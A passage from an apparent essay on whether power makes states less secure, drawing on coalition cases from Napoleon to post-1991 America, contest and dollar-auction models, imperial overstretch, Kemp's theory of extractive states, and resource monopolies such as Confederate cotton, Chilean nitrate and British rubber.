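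According to Metternich's later account, Napoleon told him that kings born to the throne could lose twenty battles and still go home, but that he could not, because his rule would end when he stopped being strong and feared. Metternich had reasons to make Napoleon look unreasonable, but if the remark is accurate, Napoleon needed more power to survive as emperor than France needed to survive as a state. A smaller France would have been safe, and in 1814 it kept slightly more territory than it had held in 1792, but it is less clear that Napoleon could have ruled a France of that size.

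Even so, Napoleon was probably wrong about his own interest. As ruler he faced six coalitions and beat the first four. A commander with an 80% chance of winning each war has only about a 26% chance of winning six in a row (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), so conquests that kept producing new wars would have been dangerous even for someone who usually won. If he had stopped in 1802, or even in 1807, he might still have had to fight Britain, but Austria, Prussia and Russia would have had much less reason to fight him together.

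### Imperial Germany

By the 1890s Germany had the most formidable army in Europe, and its industry was catching up with Britain's. France and Russia had allied against it by 1894, after Germany let its treaty with Russia lapse. Much of the coalition it faced in 1914 therefore existed before Germany decided to build a battle fleet.

The German parliament passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that eventually provided for 38 battleships. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the fleet, wanted it to be strong enough that Britain could defeat it only by losing too many ships to face other navies afterwards. It did not need to be as large as Britain's fleet to do this. He expected Britain to avoid a war and make concessions instead. The plan depended on Britain staying on bad terms with France and Russia, which had the other navies that mattered.

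Britain settled its disputes with France in 1904, mainly over Egypt and Morocco, and with Russia in 1907, over Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. These colonial agreements promised no help against Germany. Some historians think Britain's main aim was to protect India and its other possessions from the two countries best able to attack them. If they are right, the German fleet had less to do with the agreements than is usually thought.

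The evidence is better for what followed. Germany provoked a crisis over Morocco in 1905, partly to break up the Anglo-French agreement, and British and French officers responded by discussing how they might fight together. In January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a Foreign Office official, warned in a memorandum that one state having both the greatest army and the greatest navy "would compel the world to combine for the riddance of such an incubus". He thought Germany's actual intentions made little difference to this. His memorandum is direct evidence that power itself can provoke opposition, although not everyone in the British government agreed with him.

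Britain brought battleships home from distant stations and built more of them than Germany did. During the war that began in 1914, the German fleet could not break the British blockade and spent most of its time in port. In October 1918 the admirals ordered it out for a last battle. The sailors' mutiny against this order grew into the revolution that ended the monarchy.

A Germany without the fleet would still have frightened France and Russia, and Britain might still have gone to war in 1914 to save France from defeat, regardless of the German navy. So doing without the fleet would have improved Germany's position only somewhat. But the fleet did very little for German safety, caused hostility, and cost money the army could have used. Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing that a particular addition to a state's power made that state less secure.

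### Qin

China in the fourth century BC had seven major states and several smaller ones. Qin, in the west, had mountains and the Yellow River to protect it. Beginning in 356 BC, the minister Shang Yang reorganised the state for war, with conscription, direct rule by officials, and ranks that soldiers could earn by killing enemies. Qin then began taking land from its neighbours.

The other states understood the danger and several times formed a "vertical" alliance against Qin, so called because its members lay roughly from north to south. None of these alliances lasted. Qin offered separate deals to individual members, bribed their ministers and encouraged their quarrels. In 284 BC Qin joined several of the other states in a coalition against Qi, an eastern state that had just annexed a smaller neighbour. The coalition crippled Qi, which had been the state best able to resist Qin. Hui (2007),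 in *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System*, attributes Qin's success largely to this combination of reforming internally and dividing its enemies.

Qin had been one state among many for more than five hundred years when it conquered the last six major states between 230 and 221 BC, and its king took the title of First Emperor. After he died in 210 BC, courtiers forced his eldest son to kill himself and put a younger son on the throne. Conscripts began a revolt in 209 BC, nobles from the conquered states joined in, and the last Qin ruler surrendered in 206 BC, about fifteen years after the conquest was complete.

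That contrast overstates the danger of dominance. The Han dynasty took over much of Qin's territory and many of its institutions and ruled, with one interruption, for about four hundred years. If having no rivals had destroyed Qin, the Han should have fallen much sooner. Qin's harsh government, its botched succession and the speed of its conquest seem to be better explanations. Because the conquest was so fast, many people still remembered their old states and wanted them back.

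The evidence for the Qin dynasty's harshness is also open to some doubt. Han historians had reason to blame the Qin, whom their own dynasty had replaced. In the traditional story, the conscripts rebelled because rain had delayed them and the penalty for lateness was death. Archaeologists have since recovered Qin laws that punished late labourers with reprimands and fines, and excused delays caused by rain. Those rules may not have applied to soldiers, or the government may have changed them later, but they make the story less certain.

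If Qin had stopped expanding in, say, 260 BC, when it destroyed a large army from Zhao, it would have been the strongest state in China, and no neighbour could have conquered it alone. But it would have had to keep fighting to avoid falling behind, as the other six states did before Qin conquered them. Conquering them more slowly, or governing them more gently, might have been better than leaving them alone. Qin's rivals failed to stop it, and the harm came from people it already ruled, so the case does not support the argument about coalitions.

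### Rome, and the United States in the Americas

Rome, like Qin, defeated its main rivals, and it survived for centuries afterward. By 146 BC it had destroyed Carthage and broken Macedon and the Seleucid kingdom, leaving no comparable power around the Mediterranean. Its empire in the west lasted another six hundred years, and the eastern half lasted almost a thousand more after that.

Some states did try to balance. Philip V of Macedon allied with Hannibal in 215 BC, after Hannibal had won a series of battles in Italy. But Philip gave him little practical help, and most of Rome's allies in central Italy stayed loyal. Arthur Eckstein's chapter in the book by Kaufman and colleagues describes a later crisis, around 201 BC, when Philip and the Seleucid king Antiochus III were expanding at the expense of a weakened Egypt. Pergamum, Rhodes and other Greek states asked Rome for help against the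 closer threat. This was balancing, as Walt's theory predicts, but it helped a more distant and ultimately much stronger state dominate them all.

Whether Rome's dominance counts as a success depends on whether its holder is taken to be the Roman state or the republic. The state benefited for a very long time, but the republic fell because generals with armies from the provinces fought each other for control until one became emperor. Rival states had little to do with its fall. Rome is a large counterexample to the claim that other states will combine to bring down the strongest.

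The United States had an easier time in its own region. It took about half of Mexico's territory between 1845 and 1848. In 1895 it told Britain that the United States was practically sovereign on the continent and that Britain should submit its border dispute with Venezuela to arbitration. Britain accepted arbitration, and within about ten years it had also agreed to an American-controlled canal in Central America and withdrawn much of its naval strength from the region. Britain had more pressing concerns in Europe and Asia, and Canada would have been very hard to defend.

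No coalition of countries in the Americas ever threatened to overturn US dominance there, though European powers sometimes tried to limit US influence. France installed an emperor in Mexico in the 1860s, while the United States was fighting its civil war, and withdrew its troops soon after that war ended. In 1917 Germany offered Mexico an alliance and the return of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. Mexico's government considered the offer but declined, partly because it doubted that Germany could help much. The Soviet Union later gained an ally in Cuba, and its attempt to put nuclear missiles there in 1962 put the United States in more danger than at almost any other time in its history.

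Dominance in the Americas has been safe for the United States for over a century because its neighbours were weak, oceans separated it from other great powers, and those powers usually feared each other more. Its experience is poor evidence that dominance would be safe for a state without these advantages, such as Germany, which lay between France and Russia.

### The United States since 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Waltz and Christopher Layne predicted that new great powers would emerge to counter the United States. Layne has since conceded that "these predictions were wrong", though he still thinks the reasoning was correct and that China may be gradually fulfilling them. No great powers formed a military alliance against the United States in the 1990s or 2000s, even after it invaded Iraq in 2003 over the objections of France, Germany, Russia and China.

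One explanation is that the United States' lead was too large. *Unrest Assured* recounts William Wohlforth's 1999 argument that no state would be able to match American power for many decades. A coalition against such a state would be very expensive, would take years to organise and might provoke the leading state before the coalition was ready. If that is correct, the United States had reached the part of Fiammenghi's curve where more power makes a state safer again.

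Geography provides another explanation. American troops cannot reach China or Russia by land, and the United States has mostly wanted markets, bases and influence rather than other great powers' territory. Levy and Thompson regard the United States as a sea power of the British kind, and would not expect its lead to provoke an alliance against it. Many states, including Japan and Poland, also want American protection because they have much more to fear from a neighbour than from the distant United States. On this view, the United States is safe because of the kind of power it has, and a state with an equally large lead on land should not expect the same treatment.

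Nuclear weapons may matter more than either. Nuno Monteiro, whose book on unipolar politics was the subject of a roundtable on the online forum H-Diplo/ISSF, argued that nuclear deterrence changes the logic of the balance of power. Russia and China can each expect to deter an invasion without allies, so they have less need for a coalition. But the same reasoning applies to the United States. If its arsenal is enough to deter an attack, much of its remaining military lead adds little to its survival, even if that lead provides influence and protects allies.

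These explanations predict the same quiet decades after 1991, so those decades cannot be used to choose between them. But if the size of the American lead protected the United States from opposition, opposition should grow as China catches up. If geography or nuclear weapons explain the calm, it should last even then.

Some scholars think states did resist the United States after 1991, but by milder means, such as France's and Russia's use of the United Nations against the Iraq war. They call this "soft balancing". French leaders openly disliked American dominance, and Kaufman and colleagues quote the foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, saying in 1999 that all of France's foreign policy aimed at a world with several poles. Critics reply that soft balancing is a new name for ordinary diplomatic friction. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing* (2005), Brooks and Wohlforth argued that other motives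 explain the usual examples at least as well. Russia sold weapons to China, for instance, partly because its arms industry needed customers. The critics seem right that none of this did much to reduce American security. Erik Voeten drew different policy conclusions from theirs in *Unipolar politics as usual* (2011), but he too accepted that there was little evidence of powerful states trying to overthrow American primacy.

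Dominance did bring the United States some enemies that balancing theory leaves out. In his declarations of war in 1996 and 1998, Osama bin Laden complained about American troops in Saudi Arabia, who were there because the United States had taken responsibility for security in the Gulf. The attacks of 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. Most Americans would count them as a serious failure of security, even though they did not threaten the country's survival.

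Whether a real counter-coalition is forming now against the United States is disputed. Defense Priorities (2024), a Washington think tank that favours a more limited foreign policy, describes the view of "restrainers" that seeking global hegemony is self-defeating because it overextends the country and provokes others to balance against it. They can point to the "no limits" partnership that Russia and China announced in February 2022, and to the mutual defence treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in 2024. North Korea has sent soldiers to fight for Russia, and Iran has supplied it with drones. China has also armed heavily on its own, and by outside estimates its nuclear arsenal nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025.

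Brooks and Wohlforth (2023), however, maintain in *Brooks and Wohlforth Reply* that the world is still closer to having one leading power than two or several. They note that the United States has the strongest military and the largest economy, and dominates the world's alliances. The behaviour of its opponents gives their view some support. Russia and China have no treaty that commits either to fight for the other. When the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, both condemned the attack, but neither sent forces to defend Iran. Meanwhile, Finland and Sweden abandoned their military neutrality and joined NATO because they feared Russia more than the United States.

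The coalition against the United States is therefore partial, and much weaker than the ones that defeated Napoleon or Germany. Its timing fits poorly with the simple version of the balancing argument. American dominance was greatest around 2000, when opposition was mild, and opposition has become more serious as China has narrowed the gap. This fits the view that an overwhelming lead discourages rivals, and it favours the explanation based on size over the other two, although American policy also changed during those years. It also suggests a danger that American success in the 1990s concealed, which is that a state that is safe because nobody can challenge it may lose that safety as others grow. It will then face them with any resentment it caused and any commitments it took on while it was ahead.

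## What competing and extracting cost the powerful

Winning and keeping power costs money. A state that spends too much on power can weaken the economy its safety depends on, even if no coalition forms against it.

### Contests that burn the prize

In *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), the economist Gordon Tullock calculated how much rivals spend on a contest when each rival's spending raises its chance of winning but is lost whatever the outcome. In his simplest version, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

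Suppose two equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V*, and one spends *x* while the other spends *y*. The first expects to gain *V*·*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. It does best to keep spending until one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when

*V*·*y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

The same reasoning for the second rival gives *V*·*x*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1. Both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*. Substituting *x* for *y* gives *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so each rival spends a quarter of the prize's value. Together they spend half of it, and each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent a dollar.

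With *n* equal rivals, total spending rises to (*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize, so ten rivals together spend 90% of its value. Each can expect a net gain of only 1% of the prize. That gain is still positive, so the model doesn't yet show that competing is self-defeating for any one of them.

The result changes if the loser also forfeits something it already had. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the loser forfeits 100. The gap between winning and losing is now 200, so each of two rivals spends 50. Each is equally likely to gain or lose 100, so on average each ends up 50 worse off than without the contest. But a rival that spent nothing would be almost certain to lose its 100. As in Hobbes, each is right to compete if the other will, though both would be better off if they agreed not to.

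Tullock's model also gives some support to those who favour dominance. Suppose each pound one rival spends is nine times as effective as the other's. Each spends 9% of the prize's value, and the stronger one wins 90% of the time. A large lead is therefore cheap to defend, and most of the waste comes from contests between near-equals. The waste also grows when small leads in spending matter more. If the chance of winning depends on the square of each side's spending, two equal rivals together spend the full value of the prize.

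### The dollar auction

The rivals in Tullock's model choose their spending once. Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction Game* (1971) describes an auction in which rivals can keep raising theirs. The auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid and gets nothing.

In Shubik's dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders both pay what they bid. The first few bids look like bargains. Eventually one person has bid, say, 95 cents and another has bid a dollar. If the first person stops, they lose 95 cents. If they bid $1.05 and the other person stops, they lose only five cents. But the other person then faces the same choice, so the bidding can go well past a dollar. Shubik wrote that when people played the game at parties, the two bidders commonly paid a total of three to five dollars.

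The usual advice to ignore sunk costs doesn't get a bidder out of this trap. A bidder who has committed 95 cents is choosing whether to risk ten more cents for a chance at a dollar, and that looks like a good bet each round. Reluctance to write off past spending makes the trap even harder to escape. *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies* describes how this reluctance can lead whole societies to keep buildings, rituals and beliefs that they would do better to abandon.

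Barry O'Neill (1986) showed in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* that perfectly rational bidders who knew each other's budgets would not escalate. If each had $2.50 and bids rose in steps of five cents, the first would open at 60 cents and the second would drop out. Governments seldom know how much a rival can bear, so O'Neill's solution probably helps them less than it would help two people playing the auction as a party game.

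The First World War had some of this structure. In November 1916 Lord Lansdowne, a member of the British cabinet, pointed out to his colleagues that the country had suffered 1.1 million casualties and asked what another year would achieve. Most of them thought that only victory could justify the losses. Germany's leaders reasoned similarly, and the war lasted two more years. But a government could also have had good reasons to continue. Britain, for example, feared what a victorious Germany would do next, whereas the loser of Shubik's auction has nothing more to fear from the winner.

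### Overextension

Robert Gilpin argued in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) that a state expands until the cost of further expansion matches the gain, and that the position it has won then becomes harder to afford. Rivals copy the techniques that gave it a lead, so it must spend more to stay ahead. Its allies leave the fighting to it, and its citizens get used to living well and resist new taxes. Governments in this position tend to cut investment before arms or consumption, which slows growth and makes future costs harder to meet. Gilpin thought they could raise more revenue, give up commitments, or fight the challenger while they were still ahead.

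Distance makes conquest harder. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World* (Bennett, 2022) simulated the states of Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BC to AD 1500. In the model, an army far from its base needs supply officers, who need supply officers of their own, so the number of fighters falls almost exponentially with distance. For illustration, if every 100 kilometres removed a quarter of the remaining fighters, 24% would be left at 500 kilometres. Conquest therefore stops being worthwhile at some distance, even if the people beyond the border are weak.

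Paul Kennedy popularised the phrase "imperial overstretch" in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987) to describe a state whose interests and obligations have outgrown its ability to defend them all at once. Habsburg Spain was one of his main examples. Philip II fought the Ottomans, the French, the English and his own Dutch subjects, and despite silver from the Americas he stopped paying his creditors in 1557, 1560, 1575 and 1596. By Kennedy's figures, interest took about two-thirds of the crown's revenue when Philip died in 1598.

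The default of 1575 shows how debt could reduce a ruler's power. Philip's bankers stopped sending money to his army in the Netherlands. In November 1576 the unpaid soldiers mutinied and sacked Antwerp, and within days the provinces that had stayed loyal joined the rebels in demanding that the troops leave. Spain later recovered the southern provinces but never the northern ones. In the 1620s its chief minister, the Count-Duke of Olivares, tried to make the other Habsburg lands pay more towards the wars. Catalonia and Portugal both revolted in 1640, and Portugal became permanently independent.

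Debt alone does not explain Spain's decline. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell* (2014), Mauricio Drelichman and Hans-Joachim Voth reconstructed Philip's accounts and concluded that he could afford his debts in most years. They think his defaults were mostly temporary shortages of cash, and that his bankers made money overall. They estimate that his debt peaked at about 60% of national income. Britain owed roughly twice its national income after the Napoleonic Wars, yet it was the leading power for most of the next century. It could tax more effectively than Spain, and it fought few expensive wars in that period. A state seems to be in danger when its commitments grow faster than its ability to raise money.

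The Soviet Union is a harder case. American intelligence estimated in the 1980s that the Soviets spent about 15% to 17% of their output on the military, compared with about 6% in the United States. Much of this did little for Soviet survival, since the nuclear arsenal already made an invasion very unlikely. The spending surely left less for investment and consumption, but it had been heavy for decades, so it doesn't explain why the state broke up in 1991. Falling oil revenue and Mikhail Gorbachev's political reforms account for the timing better, although he wanted reform partly because the country could not keep up. Kennedy himself wrote in 1987 that the Soviet Union was not close to collapse.

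Kennedy also applied his argument to the United States, which he expected to decline relative to others, though he thought sensible leaders could manage the decline. For at least the next fifteen years, the United States instead gained on its rivals. The Soviet Union disappeared, Japan stagnated, and the United States kept its lead even as its military spending fell from about 6% of output to 3%. In 2002 Kennedy acknowledged that no state had ever been so far ahead, and he was struck by how cheaply the United States managed it.

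American finances have since worsened. In 2024 the federal government spent more on interest than on defence, which the historian Niall Ferguson regards as a warning sign for any great power. But most of the borrowing paid for pensions, health care, tax cuts and responses to crises, and military spending is still only about 3% of output. If debt eventually forces the United States to retreat, the cost of dominance will be only part of the reason.

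### Did empire pay?

Gilpin and Kennedy assume that the costs of dominance eventually exceed what it brings in. Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback tested this for Britain in *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), using company accounts and government budgets from 1860 to 1912. Investments in the empire earned more than those at home until about the mid-1880s, and less after that. British taxpayers paid for most of the empire's defence, while the self-governing colonies paid little. Davis and Huttenback concluded that the empire mostly moved money from middle-class taxpayers to a smaller and richer group of investors.

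Avner Offer (1993) replied in *The British Empire, 1870–1914: A Waste of Money?* that Britain's defence burden was not heavy compared with those of other great powers. Even without an empire, Britain would have needed a large navy because it imported so much of its food. The empire also sent more than two million men to fight in the First World War, so taxpayers before 1914 had in effect paid for insurance that Britain drew on heavily during the war.

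An empire can lose money and still help its holder survive, so Offer's point matters more here than the rate of return. The empire also gave Britain more places to defend, and Japan took several of them in 1941 and 1942. On balance, it probably still made Britain safer in both world wars, though taxpayers had reason to complain about the cost and India's soldiers had little say in the matter.

Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that a ruthless occupier could take a great deal from a modern economy. Many writers have argued that conquering such economies no longer pays, because educated workers will not produce much for an occupier. Liberman studied cases including Nazi rule in western Europe, the French occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, Japan's colonies, and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Nazi Germany charged France 400 million francs a day at first, and by later estimates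 it took more than a third of French output in some years. Modern societies had a lot to lose and depended on police and bureaucracies that the occupier could use, so relatively few troops could control them. The returns were worse for occupiers who were less willing to use force, and the Soviet Union ended up subsidising some of the countries it had first exploited.

Liberman's evidence suggests that conquest doesn't always drain the conqueror's resources. It also shows that a regime can profit from conquest and still not survive. Nazi Germany's conquests paid for much of its war effort, but the war destroyed the regime within twelve years of its taking power.

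### Extraction at home

Rulers also take resources from their own people. Luke Kemp argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that this is how states began and why they break down. He calls societies built from dominance hierarchies "Goliaths", because they look stronger than they are.

Kemp argues that three conditions let a few people dominate the rest. The first is a "lootable" resource, meaning one that others can easily see, steal and store. In an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared Egypt with New Guinea. People in both places began farming very early, but New Guinea's bananas, yams and taro rot quickly, and no state developed there. Egyptian grain ripened in plain view at a known time and kept for years, so a ruler could tax it. The second condition is weapons that a small group can keep for itself, such as bronze swords. The third is land that is hard to leave.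 Desert surrounded the Nile valley, so Egyptians who disliked their ruler had few places to go.

Other research supports the first condition. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2022) found that early hierarchies were associated more with cereals than with productive land. This helps explain where states arose but not why they fall, which is the part of Kemp's theory that matters most for whether domination defeats itself.

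Kemp thinks power tends to attract more power, so inequality grows. People near the top then compete for status, take more from those below, and make bad decisions because they are trying to keep their positions. A drought or invasion that the society could once have withstood now brings it down. Wismayer also describes Kemp's view that one aggressive city-state could push its neighbours into accepting strongmen of their own, which links extraction at home to competition abroad.

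One of Kemp's examples is Çatalhöyük, a large settlement in what is now Turkey, where people lived in houses of similar size for about a thousand years. Then, according to Wismayer, inequality roughly doubled over three centuries, and within a few more centuries the inhabitants had left. Kemp says that signs of rising inequality preceded decline in almost every case he examined. This suggests a link, but we also need to know how often inequality rose and no collapse followed. Monuments and rich graves can be signs of prosperity as well as inequality, and any society that declines must have prospered first.

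In the review *The Cost of Greatness*, Kilian (2025) notes that Kemp draws heavily on Peter Turchin. Turchin developed structural-demographic theory. According to *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, the theory traces instability to three problems that worsen each other: falling living standards, too many people competing for elite positions, and a government running out of money.

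Bennett's simulation includes a version of the second. His states reserve 5% of what their land can support for a class of warriors. While a state expands, new land supports new warriors. Once it can't expand any further, the number of warriors keeps growing until they fill 85% of the places available in some region, and the state splits into two factions that fight a civil war. Alcibiades gave the Athenians a similar warning about the danger of ceasing to expand when they debated attacking Sicily, though that danger would have been a poor reason to attack.

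The model roughly reproduces how many states there were, how large they became and how long they lasted. But its civil wars begin at 85% because Bennett set the threshold there. The match with history shows that elite competition could have produced the pattern, but other causes might produce it too.

### Whether states weaken with age

Scheffer, van Nes, Kemp and colleagues (2023) tested part of this idea in *The vulnerability of aging states*. They used survival analysis, a statistical method that medical researchers apply to patients, to estimate the risk that a state of a given age would soon end. The risk rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, as Kemp had seen in his catalogue. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years (Washington State University, *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, 2023).

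The main analysis covered 324 premodern states. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database of 291 entries gave a similar result. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that the risk of ending did not rise with age, so an empire was as likely to end at 20 years as at 200. The newer result is probably more reliable because it rests on many more cases.

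It may still exaggerate how safe young states are, since states that failed quickly left fewer traces. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) counts an entry as a state only if its institutions could work without relying on the ruler's charisma. This rule is sensible, but it tends to leave out states that died with their founders. The levelling-off is also ambiguous. If fragile states fall early, the survivors are unusually sturdy, so the average risk could stay flat even while each state was getting weaker.

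The endings in the dataset range from the complete breakdown of a society to a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. They also include Rome's change from republic to empire, when Rome was close to the height of its power. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, where Kemp worked on the data, therefore offers a stricter version in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years, and advises researchers to try both versions.

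These data link the ends of states to their age, not to dominance. Scheffer and colleagues name growing inequality and extractive institutions only as potential mechanisms, alongside environmental damage and increasing complexity. *The vulnerability of aging states* describes the result as "inviting a search for mechanisms". *Resilience* also mentions evidence that Neolithic farmers in Europe recovered more and more slowly from shocks. These farmers had no states, so if the evidence is right, societies can lose resilience without a powerful ruler.

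Size measures dominance more closely than age does, though only roughly. Kilian quotes Kemp's figures, in which states last 326 years on average, but empires of more than a million square kilometres last only 155. This is striking because large empires take time to grow. However, an empire's lifespan depends heavily on the start date chosen. Qin, for example, was short-lived only if counted from its conquest of China rather than from its founding. In another review, Open Forum's *Goliath’s curse*, the palaeontologist John Long gives the Mongol Empire's lifespan as 88 years and blames overstretch. But Mongol dynasties ruled China and much of western Asia for decades after the empire had divided, so one could also count several successful states.

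A larger database shows less of a penalty for expansion. Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025), in *Cliopatria*, compared the size and duration of nearly 700 states that had reached at least 100,000 square kilometres and lasted at least 50 years. Most of them, including the largest, survived for only a few centuries. States became much bigger after 500 BC, but they didn't last longer. On this evidence, conquering more land didn't protect states, but it didn't clearly shorten their lives either.

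*Moral Collapse and State Failure* (Blanton et al., 2020) offers the most direct comparison of harsh and moderate rule, covering 30 premodern states. States that taxed fairly, provided public services and limited their rulers lasted somewhat longer than autocratic ones, but when they fell, the collapse was more severe because people had come to depend on them. This gives Kemp's view some support, but much less than his talk of a curse suggests.

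Reviewers have mostly liked the book. Kilian finds it well documented and generally persuasive, though he thinks its value lies less in strict accuracy than in changing how readers see the past. The sharpest disagreement Long reports is with Jared Diamond, author of *Collapse* (2005), who still blames the ruin of Easter Island on deforestation by the islanders. Kemp blames slavery and disease brought by outsiders. A 2024 study of ancient DNA favours Kemp's account, as it found no sign of a population crash there before Europeans arrived. If Kemp is right, a foreign power harmed Easter Island, and its history provides little evidence about whether rulers destroy themselves.

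### Rulers and subjects

When a state fell, those at the top usually lost the most. One estimate that Resilience cites puts inequality in the late western Roman Empire at three-quarters of the theoretical maximum, so most of its people had little wealth to lose. Kemp told Wismayer that in the decade after Somalia's government fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by 20%. But the government had been fighting a civil war, so conditions were already bad before it fell, and a famine in 1992 killed more than 200,000 people.

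Rome's subjects didn't all gain either. Bryan Ward-Perkins, in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), points to the loss of good pottery, tiled roofs and coins, which ordinary people had used. Taller skeletons and lower inequality don't necessarily show that people were better off overall. After a collapse or a plague, the survivors may have more land and food each because so many others have died. The Black Death, for example, reduced inequality in Europe.

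Rulers have much less reason to fear a risk that builds up over two centuries than their dynasties do. Suppose heavy extraction eventually raises a state's chance of falling from 0.2% to 0.6% a year. Over two centuries, its chance of falling would be about 70% at the higher rate, compared with 33% at the lower one. But a king who starts extracting more and reigns for twenty years may die before the risk has risen much, keeping what he took and leaving his successors to face most of the danger.

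## Control of a scarce resource

Resource dominance means controlling so much of a scarce good that others depend on the holder for it. Rulers with this control can take money from foreigners who need the good as well as from their own subjects. It could harm the holder if high prices or threats drive customers to substitutes, or if the holder comes to depend on income that later stops.

### How customers escape

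A seller's power depends on how many sales it loses when it raises its price. Economists call this elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought or supplied for each 1% rise in price. Kaplow and Shapiro (2007), in *Antitrust*, show that a seller with a share *s* of the market faces a demand elasticity of

(market demand elasticity + (1 − *s*) × rivals' supply elasticity) / *s*.

They assume that every seller offers the same product and that the rivals take the price as given.

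Suppose a seller supplies 80 of every 100 units, so *s* is 0.8. In the short run, let the elasticity of market demand be 0.2 and that of rivals' supply 0.1. These elasticities are illustrative. If the price rises by 10%, buyers use two units fewer and rivals produce 0.2 units more. The seller loses 2.2 of its 80 units, or 2.75%, so the elasticity of the demand it faces is 0.275. Its revenue rises by about 7%, and it has less to produce. Raising the price increases the seller's profit as long as this elasticity stays below 1.

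Given enough time, buyers can redesign their products and rivals can open new mines. Suppose the long-run elasticity is 0.8 for demand and 2 for rivals' supply. The same 10% price rise then cuts demand by eight units and brings four more from rivals, so the seller loses 12 of its 80 units. The elasticity of demand for the seller's own output is therefore 1.5, and its revenue falls by 6.5%. The seller's power is limited but still considerable, since its most profitable price is three times the cost of producing an extra unit. If its share drops to half the market and nothing else changes, the elasticity rises to 3.6 and the most profitable price falls to about 1.4 times that cost.

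A seller that loses its dominance has not necessarily been harmed by seeking it. Suppose a seller that could earn 10 a year in a competitive market instead earns 30 a year for ten years, and then only 5 a year because its customers have gone elsewhere. After the first ten years it is 200 ahead, and the later shortfall of 5 a year would take another forty years to cancel that gain.

### Cotton in 1861

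In the late 1850s the United States supplied 77% of the cotton Britain used, according to Beckert's *Emancipation and Empire* (2004). Nearly all of it came from the South. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative estimates that one in six people in England depended on the cotton industry for a living, and Beckert quotes estimates of up to one in four. When the southern states went to war in 1861, their leaders expected Britain would have to recognise the Confederacy to get cotton.

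They therefore stopped selling it. The historian Jim Powell points out in *British cotton and the American Civil War* (2021) that the Confederate embargo stopped exports completely in July 1861, when the Union's naval blockade was still too new to be effective. The Confederacy left enforcement to its states. Louisiana barred cotton from New Orleans after 10 October. *American Heritage* quotes a South Carolinian who told the London *Times* that Britain would have to recognise the Confederacy by the end of that month.

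The embargo hurt the Confederacy before it hurt Britain. British merchants had stockpiled about a million bales of cotton, so the shortage did not become severe until late 1862, according to Mississippi History Now's *Cotton and the Civil War*. By early 1863 more than 500,000 people in Lancashire were receiving public assistance. But the Essential Civil War Curriculum explains that the Union navy had blockaded the southern ports by the time the Confederacy lifted its embargo. The Confederacy had given up sales during the months when they would have been easiest to make. The loss may have been smaller than it sounds, because planters had shipped most of the 1860 crop before the war began.

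British manufacturers turned to other growers. Beckert gives their exports in millions of pounds by weight:

| Exporter | 1860 | 1862 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 346 | 395 | 525 |
| Egypt | 50 | 82 | 251 |
| Brazil | 27 | 31 | 61 |

The price of Indian cotton quadrupled in the first two years of the war, while India's exports rose by only 14% between 1860 and 1862. That implies a short-run supply elasticity of roughly 0.1. India's share of British supplies rose from 16% to 75% in those two years, but largely because American cotton had disappeared and Indian merchants sent Britain cotton that would otherwise have gone to China.

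Confederate leaders were therefore right that nobody could quickly replace their cotton, but wrong about what Britain would do without it. Britain had Canada to defend and bought a lot of American wheat, and many people in Britain opposed slavery. Beckert thinks the new supplies also made cotton merchants and manufacturers more sympathetic to the Union, because they could see the industry might survive without slaves.

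The Confederacy lost the war mainly because of defeats on land, though the embargo made its position somewhat worse. The South's dominance in cotton outlasted the Confederacy. The region exported more cotton in 1880 than in 1860, and the United States remained the world's leading cotton exporter until 1937.

### Nitrate, rubber and oil

Chile fought Peru and Bolivia between 1879 and 1884 and won control of almost all the world's commercially useful sodium nitrate, which farmers needed for fertiliser and armies for explosives. For about forty years, export taxes on nitrate provided roughly half of the Chilean government's revenue. Then in 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia using nitrogen from the air, and in 1913 the company BASF opened the first factory to use his method. When war cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate the following year, it rushed to build more.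 Chile supplied more than half of the world's commercial nitrogen in 1913, about a quarter in the late 1920s and less than a tenth by the mid-1930s.

Chile's taxes made substitutes for its nitrate more attractive, but chemists had other reasons to look for them. Many feared that the deposits would run out, and Germany knew that Britain could blockade it. Chile would probably have lost its monopoly even if it had charged less. Because Chile depended on nitrate and copper, its exports fell by about four-fifths in the Depression, its president resigned, and its government stopped paying foreign creditors. But by then Chile had collected the nitrate tax for decades, and it is hard to argue that the country would have been richer or safer without the deposits.

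Britain provoked a response more directly, by restricting rubber exports. In 1922 its colonies, mainly Malaya and Ceylon, produced about 70% of the world's rubber, and many plantations were losing money because prices had collapsed. The restrictions began that November, and the price rose from less than 20 cents a pound to more than a dollar in 1925. Smallholders in the Dutch East Indies planted and tapped more trees, and American companies recycled more old tyres. The tyre maker Harvey Firestone leased land in Liberia, and Henry Ford started a plantation in Brazil. By 1927 the British colonies produced little more than half of the world's rubber, and Britain ended the restrictions in November 1928.

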